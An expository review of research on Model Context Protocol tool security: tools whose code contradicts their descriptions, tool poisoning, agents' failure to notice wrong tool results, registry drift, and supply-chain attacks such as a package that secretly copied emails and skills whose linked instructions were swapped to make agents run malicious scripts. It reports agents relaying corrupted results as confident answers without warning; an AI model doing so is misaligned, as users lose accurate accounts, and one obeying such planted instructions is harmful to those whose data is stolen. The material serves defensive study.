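Most scanners look for signs of attack, so they can pass a harmless tool that does something other than what its description says. Shi and colleagues found an MCP tool that is described as providing local weather forecasts but returns exchange rates.

### Seven kinds of mismatch

Shi and colleagues call such a mismatch a description-code inconsistency. They count the tool's name and input format as part of the description, because the model sees those too. A tool is inconsistent if its functions differ from the ones its description claims, or if running it has effects on its surroundings that the description doesn't declare. In symbols:

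inconsistent = Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

Φ (phi) stands for the tool's functions, Ψ (psi) for its effects, and ⊈ means "is not a subset of". Functions must match exactly, so a description is inconsistent if it claims functions the code lacks or omits functions the code has. The code's effects only have to be among those the description declares, so a description that lists a file deletion that never happens is still consistent as far as effects go.

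Shi and colleagues distinguish seven subtypes, which they illustrate with a tool that searches files:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
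| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

The ambiguous case fits the definition awkwardly because its description, "Process local files", is true of a file search. But the description is so vague that it would be equally true of a tool that deletes files.

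### How DCIChecker compares text and code

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker to find these mismatches at scale. The program reads a server's source code without running it, looks for the four usual ways of registering a tool, and extracts each tool's name, input format and description.

DCIChecker then gathers the code behind the tool. It starts from the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It skips routine libraries, such as those for arithmetic. It also lists calls that could have outside effects, such as network requests, and any fixed web addresses they use. For the file search that leaks data, the result would include the search function, the helper that uploads the query, and the address that receives it. Three levels are usually enough, because only 4.7% of the calls at that depth led to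 further functions in the project.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each description with its bundle twice. One prompt asks whether the two are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent. Each time, the model must explain its answer and name the subtype of any mismatch. If both answers give the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, a third prompt gives the model both explanations and asks it to decide.

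Asking twice helps because the way a question is framed can sway a language model's answer. Shi and colleagues compared the prompts on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand:

| Prompts used | Inconsistent tools caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Are they consistent?" | 47.2% | 95.9% |
| "Are they inconsistent?" | 100% | 78.8% |
| Both, with arbitration | 97.5% | 96.0% |

Used alone, the first prompt missed more than half of the inconsistent tools, and about a fifth of the second prompt's flags were wrong. Their answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so the third prompt often decided the result.

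The 97.5% probably overstates the share of inconsistent tools that DCIChecker catches in practice. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and five of the passed tools (2.5%) were inconsistent. In the full survey, DCIChecker passed 15,123 tools. If 2.5% of those were also inconsistent, it missed about 380. It correctly flagged about 1,830, so it would have caught about 83% of the inconsistent tools. This estimate is rough because it depends on just five tools, but the 96% figure for correct flags doesn't have the same problem.

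DCIChecker also did well on 280 mismatches that Shi and colleagues created from consistent tools. It caught 237 of the 240 unambiguous ones, but only 26 of the 40 ambiguous ones. People would probably also disagree about when a description becomes too vague.

Security scanners are a poor substitute for checking code against its description. Of the 197 inconsistent tools in the real sample, Snyk Agent Scan raised an alert of at least medium severity for 50, and Semgrep, a widely used static scanner, flagged 5. Some of those alerts may have concerned unrelated problems. The comparison favours DCIChecker, because its verdicts determined the sample, but the scanners' low figures make sense, since a tool that fails to search the cloud, for example, contains neither an attack nor a vulnerability.

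### One tool in nine

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 Python servers from Guo and colleagues' collection. It extracted 19,200 tools and found 1,907 of them (9.93%) inconsistent with their descriptions. But 2,170 of the tools had no description to compare with the code. Among the 17,030 that did, the share was 11.2%, and adding the inconsistent tools that DCIChecker is estimated to have missed would raise it to about 13%. At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 35% of the servers.

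Some developers may have left out descriptions by accident. The Python toolkit for MCP can take a tool's description from its docstring, the explanatory text at the top of a function. A developer who doesn't write a docstring may publish a tool that gives the model only a name and input format.

Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared effects 24.8%. The largest subtype was overclaimed functionality, at 35.4%. Shi and colleagues suggest that many descriptions advertise features that the developers planned but never built.

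Some descriptions claim safeguards that the code lacks. One trading tool's description says that the user must approve each order, but the code submits orders immediately. Another tool's description says that it converts PDF files locally, but the code uploads them to an outside service. Someone with confidential files might choose that tool because of the false claim. Shi and colleagues don't accuse the developers of malice, since a description can become false when someone changes the code without updating the description.

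The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools each made up 8.3% of the total but accounted for 60.3% of all cases. A registry could therefore fix most of the known mismatches by contacting fewer than 200 publishers. But the survey counts every tool once, so it doesn't measure how often agents call the inconsistent ones.

### A clear description can be false

Registries such as Glama already grade descriptions, but mainly on how clear and complete they are. Glama cites a finding that 97% of descriptions have a defect, which comes from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Three language models rated each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and an average below 3 on any criterion counted as a defect. The most common defects were failing to state the tool's limitations (89.8%) and failing to explain when to use it (89.3%).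 Servers maintained by companies did not score significantly better than those maintained by volunteers. For example, the entire description of PayPal's invoice tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

Hasan and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the descriptions of the 202 tools in a benchmark called MCP-Universe. They ran the tools by hand to collect realistic examples and find limitations. Agents using the new descriptions completed more of the benchmark's 231 tasks, a median gain of 5.85 percentage points across four models. Results got worse in 4 of 24 combinations of model and subject area, such as web searching with GLM-4.5. Agents also took a median of 67% more steps, which makes each task more expensive.

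For three of the four models, the comparison relies on earlier results published by the benchmark's creators, so other differences between the runs may have contributed to the measured changes. Hasan and colleagues tested both sets of descriptions themselves only on the fourth, Qwen3-Next. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2%, and its average number of steps fell from 9.5 to 7.0. But the paper also reports that 74% of this model's tasks took more steps, which seems to conflict with the lower average. The evidence that better descriptions improve success rates is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they affect the number of steps.

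Clear descriptions also help a tool get chosen over similar ones. Wang, Li and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers that did similar jobs, and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group (*From Docs to Descriptions*, 2026). GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The paper doesn't report how often the model chose the same servers before the rewriting, so some may already have had an advantage.

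The clearer descriptions may still be false. In Hasan and colleagues' study, the models that rated the descriptions didn't see any code, so they could have given full marks to a suitably detailed version of "Search local and cloud files by name" even if the tool never searched the cloud.

Wang and colleagues looked for false statements by using GPT-4o mini to compare the descriptions of 10,831 servers, collected in March 2025, with their code. This produced a list of 18 kinds of defect. The most common was a repeated tool name (7,894 cases), which can confuse a model choosing between servers but isn't a false statement. They also counted 3,449 cases where an input was explained wrongly and 572 where a description claimed behaviour the code didn't have.

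In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave identical servers different descriptions. The model chose servers with accurate descriptions 15.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for inaccurate ones. But it couldn't see the code, so it couldn't directly tell which descriptions were accurate. It may have preferred the accurate descriptions because they gave more precise details about inputs, in which case equally precise false details might have worked as well. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues also found that some edits to a description can drastically increase how often models use a tool instead of its competitors.

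### Writing the description from the code

One remedy is to ignore the publisher's description and generate a new one from the code. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this, mainly to prevent tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions or misleading praise into a description.

TRUSTDESC first isolates the code that a tool can reach. In one example, a tool for finding research papers uses a shared function that can filter results by year, but the tool never passes it a year. A model given the whole function might wrongly describe the tool as able to filter by year, so TRUSTDESC removes the filtering code.

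Before a language model writes a description from the remaining code, TRUSTDESC deletes the developer's comments, shortens function and variable names to at most 20 characters, and removes promotional words from them. Otherwise, a publisher could influence the new description by naming a function `best_search`.

Finally, TRUSTDESC checks the description by running the tool. A model turns each testable claim into a small task, an agent carries it out, and a model acting as judge reads the log. The first description of one spreadsheet tool said the tool would add a missing equals sign to the start of a formula. When the agent tried a formula without one, the tool returned an error. TRUSTDESC deleted the claim and added that formulas must start with an equals sign.

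Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the generated ones, a difference of seven or eight tasks. The researchers derived half of the tasks from the generated descriptions, which may have given those descriptions an advantage. The generated descriptions contained none of the malicious or misleading wording from seven known examples of tool poisoning.

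Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest commercial model tested, produced a description in 26 seconds for $0.013. At that price, new descriptions for the roughly 362,000 tools in Shree's figures would cost about $4,700, if their source code were available.

The generated descriptions conveyed safety less well. Ye and colleagues had the agent choose between original tools and copies with the security checks removed. It chose the less secure copy 41.6% of the time, not much below the 50% expected by chance. When they disabled two of a tool's features instead, the agent chose the worse copy only 14.5% of the time. A missing security check usually doesn't stop an agent from completing its task the way a missing feature can.

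### Checks before publication

Shi and colleagues propose that registries check for inconsistencies before they list a tool, show the result to users, and reject clear mismatches. This would leave publishers in charge of their own descriptions. About one in 25 of DCIChecker's flags was wrong, so publishers would need a way to appeal. Publishers could easily resolve many of the correct flags by deleting claims about features that don't exist.

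For undeclared effects, Shi and colleagues also recommend structured metadata, which programs can read more reliably than prose. MCP has had a simple version since March 2025, in the form of annotations. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
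| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches outside its local environment | Yes |

The defaults are cautious. If a publisher leaves out all four, a client should assume that the tool may make destructive changes, that repeating a call may be unsafe, and that the tool has contact with the outside world.

Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should rely on these labels only when they trust the server, but the labels still have some uses. A company that wrote its own server could reasonably let an agent call that server's read-only tools without asking the user each time. A client can also act on an untrusted server's label that a tool is destructive, because asking the user for confirmation does little harm if the label is wrong. To enforce a read-only restriction, the client has to limit the server's access, for example by running it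 where it can't change the user's files.

*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) reports that developers had submitted five proposals for new annotations by March 2026. The Model Context Protocol's interest group on tool annotations still lists how they should relate to trust and security as an open question. New annotations would let honest publishers disclose more, but somebody would have to verify the added claims. Registries could check some of them automatically, for instance by searching the code behind a "read-only" tool for commands that write or delete files.

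### Where the comparison stops

A tool whose code matches its description can still give wrong results. The faulty currency converter divides by the exchange rate when it should multiply, so under a strict reading of the definition, its code is inconsistent with its description. DCIChecker might catch this if its model checks the arithmetic. But the model might also label the code a match for "Convert an amount from one currency to another" because the function fetches an exchange rate, applies it to an amount and returns a number.

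TRUSTDESC could make the converter's description match its code without fixing the code. It might generate the description "Divides the amount by the exchange rate and returns the result". If it tested this claim with 100 dollars and a rate of 0.90, the converter would return 111.11 and the claim would pass. Because TRUSTDESC checks the description against the code, it can't reveal that the code is wrong. A model given the new description might choose a different tool, but only if it could determine which way round the rate was.

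An auditor can't make this comparison for a remote server whose publisher keeps the code private. Ye and colleagues excluded such servers, and dropped 8 of the 20 they had randomly selected because those were remote or required a paid account. Even a server with public code often relies on a remote service. Of the 7,562 calls that DCIChecker identified as potentially having outside effects, 3,606 were network calls. An auditor who reads the converter's code can see that it requests an exchange rate, but not how the remote service calculates that rate.

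## Would anyone notice a tool that returns wrong answers?

When a tool's code is private, nobody can check the tool's description against the code, but a wrong result may still reveal the fault if someone notices it. For 100 dollars, the faulty currency converter returns 111.11 euros instead of 90. A typical format check accepts any number, and even a stricter one that required a positive number with two decimal places would accept 111.11.

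Even a limit on plausible values might not exclude a result of 111 euros for 100 dollars, because that was about the correct value in 2001. The same fault is far easier to spot in yen. At 150 yen to the dollar, the converter would return 0.67 yen for 100 dollars instead of 15,000, and most users would notice the mistake.

Format checks therefore miss the error, so the agent or the tool's users would have to notice it. The agent reads the result first, and users might report the error.

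### What people report

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, sorted the faults that people had reported in MCP servers. They started with 13,555 GitHub repositories that use the MCP toolkit for Python and dropped unpopular projects, tutorials and others that didn't fit, which left 279. They collected these projects' closed issues, which are problem reports that developers have finished handling. A language model picked out 3,282 that described bugs. Taraghi and colleagues grouped these by topic, kept the 407 that concerned MCP itself, and labelled each by hand with one or more causes.

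| Where the fault lay | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 133 (31.7%) | The same tool appeared twice in the list |
| Between the server and the user's application | 120 (28.6%) | The application couldn't find the program that starts the server |
| Server setup | 115 (27.4%) | The installation lacked a required package |
| Documentation | 29 (6.9%) | The sample settings misspelled the name of a password variable |
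| Ordinary programming | 22 (5.3%) | A syntax error crashed the server at start-up |

Most of the examples are easy to notice because something fails to start or connect. Only five of the 419 labels (1.2%) marked faults in a tool's own logic, where the server logs an operation as successful but it doesn't have the intended effect. For example, a tool might ignore one of its parameters.

Tools could still return wrong results often. Taraghi and colleagues kept only issues about MCP and set aside 2,875 other bugs from the same projects. A report about the converter would probably have been among them, because dividing when you should multiply is an arithmetic mistake that has nothing to do with the protocol.

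In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied only faults that appear while a server is running. From 473 actively maintained repositories, they selected the 200 with the most fault reports. They searched the discussions for MCP-related terms, read the 2,016 that matched, and confirmed 833 faults. The largest classes were faults in tools (23.0%), data and its format (17.6%), and stored state and settings (17.2%). They too excluded general programming errors, which made up 80 of the 100 reports in a trial sample.

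In one example from Owotogbe and colleagues, a server that stores notes returned an empty result when a search path contained an underscore, even though matching notes existed. The same kind of search worked with a hyphen. An agent that received the empty result would reasonably tell the user that there were no such notes. The researchers mention other servers that reported success despite behaving incorrectly, but they don't count them.

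Surveys of developers suggest that problems with tool results are common. Of the 55 developers surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues, 67% had encountered faults in how a server passes on a tool's result, a class that includes reporting success after the tool has failed. Of the 41 surveyed by Taraghi and colleagues, two-thirds had encountered problems with tool responses, more than had encountered any other kind of fault. But both classes also include problems that are easy to notice, such as one server's responses growing from about 5,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads) to more than 250,000.

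Issue reports undercount silent failures because someone has to notice a fault before reporting it. Suppose a server has ten faults that crash it and ten that make its results slightly wrong. If users notice nine of the crashes but only one of the wrong results, the issue tracker will make crashes look nine times as common. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that their counts don't estimate how common each fault is, partly because GitHub shows only what developers choose to report. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) deliberately looked for silent failures and confirmed 91 in 15 scientific tools.

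### A broken calculator

An agent reads every result, including those that no person sees, so it could in principle catch errors that users miss. But in an early test, reported in *Tools Fail*, language models often copied a tool's wrong answer and made up a justification for it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with an answer from a rigged calculator. They had changed a digit, made the number much larger or smaller, or flipped its sign. The models' accuracy fell as much as 47% below what they achieved with no calculator.

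A simple warning that the tool could be wrong helped some models a lot. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, it got 46% of the problems right without the warning and 81% with it. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's answers, without solving the problems. The models found errors more easily in problems they could solve themselves, though the larger models also caught most of the errors in problems they couldn't.

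An agent has less information for checking the converter's answers. An arithmetic problem contains everything needed to check the result, but a user who wants a conversion rarely supplies the exchange rate, and today's rate isn't in a model's training data. The model might still flag a result that values a dollar above a euro, since a dollar has usually been worth less than a euro in recent years.

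### Errors with and without a message

Newer models still miss many wrong results. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. In most trials, a program interfered with one tool call. Sometimes it produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that the tool was unavailable. Sometimes it let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by dropping an item from a list or changing a number by 20% to 60%. The converter's answer, which is 23% too high, falls within that range.

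A language model then classified whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem. The model was not told which trials contained a fault. Its classifications matched a person's on 85.9% of the 92 trials that the person also classified.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
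| A normal result, with no fault added | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row matters because an agent that complained about every result would catch every wrong one and be useless. The agents complained about 58.8% of the wrong values. If they complain about 26.8% of results regardless of content, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values: (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8). With the same correction, they noticed 88% of explicit errors.

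Some of the 26.8% may be reactions to real obstacles in the simulated services, such as failed logins, rather than false alarms. Subtracting the 26.8% still makes sense because such obstacles can occur in the other trials too. The figure for wrong values is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 46% to 71%, because the same 24 tasks recur throughout.

Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction didn't help, as the models noticed 60.6% of the wrong values without it and 59.6% with it. Kraishan suggests that a general reminder may lose its effect when an agent is in the middle of a plan, whereas the models with the broken calculator had only one answer to judge.

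Another measure compares the final state of the simulated services with that of a fault-free run, so it captures what the agent changed but not what it told the user. When tools returned wrong values, the states matched 60.4% of the time, only slightly less than the 63.3% for pairs of fault-free runs. An agent that replies "111.11 euros" to a question about 100 dollars has changed nothing, so it would count as having fully recovered.

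Agents also do not always warn the user when they have doubts. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports tests of 14 models in which researchers corrupted the results of web searches, code execution and questions to another model. The agents adopted 68.0% of the corrupted search results and more than a third of those from each of the other tools. In some cases, agents questioned the result in their reasoning, or even had the right answer there, but still gave the user the wrong one, rarely with a warning.

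*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents that benefited from reliable tools sometimes did worse with persistently misleading ones than with no feedback.

### Answers built on half the data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded agents' final answers to the user. They gave four models eight tools, including a file reader, a database and a calculator, and set 30 tasks with known answers. They then introduced nine types of fault, such as a locked database, a refused login or a result missing some of its data. This produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

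| Model | Confident wrong answer | Correct | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Kaynar and colleagues call the confident wrong answers fabrications, which is sometimes too harsh. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent should perhaps have noticed that rows were missing, but it didn't invent anything. By their usage, an agent that repeated the converter's 111.11 would also be fabricating.

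The agents gave confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs with truncated data, but in only 15.3% of runs where the system denied them permission to read a file. When denied permission, they mostly admitted that they couldn't do the task. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the 307 runs where truncation was applied, there was nothing to cut and the agent got its normal result.

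Some of these mistakes might have happened without the fault. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without one, but they don't report how often the agents were wrong in those runs, so their main results lack the baseline that Kraishan provides. Their second experiment makes up for much of this by changing only what the same tool call returned in the same tasks. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned truncated data and in 16.0% when it explicitly refused, so the content of the result explains much of the difference. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a similar pattern on different tasks, where wrong content without an error message caused the sharpest drops in performance.

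It's less clear whether more reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. But when Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, the share of faults the reasoning models noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower. The comparisons differ because Kaynar and colleagues took reasoning away from the same models, while Kraishan used separately trained ones. Kraishan's three pairs are also too few to settle the question.

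### Can a monitor catch the mistake?

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that reviews an agent's work. Before the agent submits its final answer, a program checks whether the figures in the answer appear in any tool's output. It also recalculates sums, averages and counts from the data the agent retrieved. A stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checks that the agent has answered the question it was asked. The same model gives advice during the task, but only after an error appears. If the final answer fails a check, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

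The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. The advice during the task alone required an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, gave fewer correct answers with the monitor as well as fewer wrong ones.

The monitor helped much less with truncated data, lowering confident wrong answers from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of those 324 runs because no error message had appeared. The recalculation couldn't help with the missing revenue either, since adding up the same half of the rows gives the same $32,000.

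The monitor would miss the converter's error in the same way. It would look for 111.11 in the tool's output, find it, and accept the answer. It would need an exchange rate from another source to detect the error.

Telling the agents never to make up data had a similarly limited effect. Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but they didn't fall when data was missing (38% before, 40% after), because the instruction doesn't help an agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete.

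### What audits can leave to the agent

These experiments suggest that a package audit can be less strict about tools that fail with a clear error message, because the agent will usually see the message and the user will often hear that the task failed. But if the audit doesn't check results, the agent has to, and it may miss half of the wrong results that look plausible. A registry therefore can't assume that agents or users will notice the errors it overlooks.

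The researchers inserted the faults themselves, so their experiments measured how often agents notice a wrong result but not how often real tools return one. Estimating the harm requires both rates. If one result in 100 is wrong and agents miss half of those, users get five wrong answers per 1,000 calls. If one in 10,000 is wrong and agents still miss half, users get five per 100,000. We can't tell from the issue reports which error rate is closer to the truth, because they leave out faults that nobody noticed.

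Real faults may also be harder or easier to notice than artificial ones. Kraishan's program interfered only once per trial, so an agent could sometimes see that a list was shorter than it had been a moment earlier. The converter is wrong every time, so an agent wouldn't see such a change, and converting its answer back into dollars would seem to confirm it. But a tool that is always wrong also gives its many users more chances to catch the error by comparing its answers with a bank's.

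Most of the models that Kraishan and Kaynar and colleagues tested were small or are no longer new, and stronger ones may be more suspicious. But to get the right answer, an agent that doubts the converter still has to find today's exchange rate from a source it has better reason to trust.

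## What can change after a tool has passed?

Suppose the author of the currency converter corrects its code. It now multiplies 100 dollars by 0.90, the number of euros to the dollar, and returns 90, so even a registry that tested results would pass it. A month later, the service that supplies the rate starts quoting dollars per euro instead, about 1.1111. The converter returns 111.11 again, although nobody has touched its code. (The old, faulty version would now be right.)

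An audit result therefore applies to one version of a tool at one time. Several things can change afterwards, and the tool's author controls only some of them:

| What can change | Who can change it | Does the tool get a new version number? |
|---|---|---|
| The package | Its publisher | Normally |
| Its dependencies | Other developers | No |
| The descriptions a server sends | Whoever publishes or runs the server | Not necessarily |
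| A remote service behind the tool | The service's operator | Not necessarily |
| A web page that a skill tells the agent to read | Whoever controls the page | No |

Researchers call such changes drift. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for drift that version numbers don't show. They recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers, then repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks while keeping the servers' versions fixed. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

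Three of the seven were weather tools with updated content. Another recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and by day 55 its responses no longer matched the recorded ones at all, while two other tools on the same server hadn't changed. The last three relied on a library that could be any version within a range spanning two major releases, and after a reinstall their error messages had a different form. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice, and 59 tools are too few to estimate how common such changes are.

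### A census of changing servers

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured drift across the whole official MCP Registry, using 72,606 version records from 21,643 servers between September 2025 and August 2026. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages, and any remote server addresses with those of the next version.

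| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any of the three | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. Any rewritten description counts, even one that only fixes a typo, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had a rewritten description. The 40.6% is therefore a poor measure of danger. The percentages also exclude servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed something and 1.7% moved to a different host.

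Those moves, by 370 servers, matter most for security because an agent's requests, and any private data in them, now go to a different computer under the same name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The protocol also doesn't notify users who have already installed the server of the move.

Version numbers were of little use for spotting these changes. Kraishan found the changes in the census by comparing versions, so each came with a new version record, but a new number doesn't show that a server has moved. A server can also change its tools' descriptions and input formats without a new version number or any other trace in the registry, because none of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition. Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compares successive releases of MCP servers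 and finds that 54.6% of the original tools had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version.

Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding from Kraishan's scanner. The most common such finding was that the server accepted connections without authentication. Kraishan estimates that about a third of the servers with high-severity findings were probably false alarms. The comparison also doesn't adjust for project size, and larger projects were more likely to have findings. Kraishan suggests that less carefully run projects tend to have both problems. If so, silent changes could help a registry decide which servers to inspect first.

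A second study of the same registry is more reassuring. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed it through 120 snapshots between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Three-quarters of the servers had no changes to their entries, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Over 30 days, about 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed.

New servers changed most often, which fits Kraishan's finding that, among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Server authors are probably just correcting their listings soon after publishing them, before most users arrive, which would weaken Kraishan's conclusion that a typical user's review is out of date the same day.

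Both studies examine what a server's listing contains, but an operator can later replace all of the server's code without changing the listing.

### The sixteenth version of postmark-mcp

In September 2025, a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the developer had copied Postmark's code from GitHub and that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which secretly copied every email to the developer's server. Postmark describes the same sequence of events and says it had nothing to do with the package. A public malware advisory, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16.

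An audit of the previous version could have been correct and still useless to anyone who upgraded. The agents had little chance of noticing, because each email reached its recipient and the tool reported success.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the developer first uploaded postmark-mcp on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so the package's clean record lasted about two days. Koi, however, describes the package as a trusted part of developers' daily work by the time it became malicious.

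The damage is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at 1,643. Sixteen versions of Tenable's empty test package would have got about 2,200 downloads, mostly from automated scanners, so postmark-mcp may have had very few real users.

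When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations but left the existing copies running.

### A skill whose files never changed

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed that a skill can become dangerous without any change to its files. Its test skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to build web pages with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill's instructions had the agent install software by following the steps at a web address AIR controlled. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the address at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and that every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe.

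AIR got the skill into a popular GitHub collection with 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with new instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace, so it had a commercial reason to make the problem look large. The method works whatever the true number is. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills fetching outside pages are risky because the pages can change after someone vets the skill.

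A scanner could have flagged the link itself because the agent was told to follow instructions that somebody could rewrite. But it would then also flag many honest skills that send agents to an official installation guide.

### Clones that turned malicious

Criminals used a similar delay the following month. Someone copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a similar name. On 5 July 2026, the skills in this copy appeared on skills.sh, a public registry, with files identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The skills stayed on the registry for another 22 days and were on its trending list for much of that time.

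This timeline comes from *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August by Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The registry displayed a total of 1.7 million installs across the cloned skills. That total may include the same user many times, and it covers the days when the skills were still clean. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attacker robbed.

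The same attacker also published two malicious Python packages on PyPI. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Those packages were malicious when they first appeared, but a check of the skills on the day they were listed would have found clean files.

Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. An audit can't detect harmful content in these packages while they are empty.

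### Pinning a version

Pinning means installing one exact version of a tool and refusing any other. The strictest way to do this is to record a hash, a fingerprint of a file's contents. A matching hash proves that the file is the same one somebody audited.

Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the malicious line. A pin would also have protected people who installed the Paperclip clones before 11 July, if it covered every file. The attacker put the harmful step in a secondary document that an agent opens only during setup, so a hash of SKILL.md alone could have missed it.

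AIR's skill would have passed any such check because the change happened on a website. Its users would have been safe only if the skill had included a copy of the installation guide, so that the hash covered the instructions too.

A package's hash doesn't cover its dependencies unless the project also pins their exact versions. This is why three tools in the study by Chen and colleagues changed after a reinstall. However, a pinned tool gets no security fixes until someone reviews the new version and updates the pin.

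### Comparing descriptions at each connection

A client can save a server's tool definitions when the user first approves the server, then compare them with the definitions it sends at each later connection. If they match, the model is reading the same text as before. This would catch an attacker who adds hidden instructions to a description after approval.

It wouldn't have caught postmark-mcp, because according to Koi the added line of code was the only change. For the same reason, it would have missed most of the sabotaged servers that King and colleagues tested.

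Legitimate updates would also trigger the warning. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version. Users who get frequent warnings may start approving changes without reading them. A client could reduce this problem by showing which words had changed.

### When to scan again

Rescanning tests the tool as it is now, but it uses the same kind of scanner, so the new result proves no more than the first one did.

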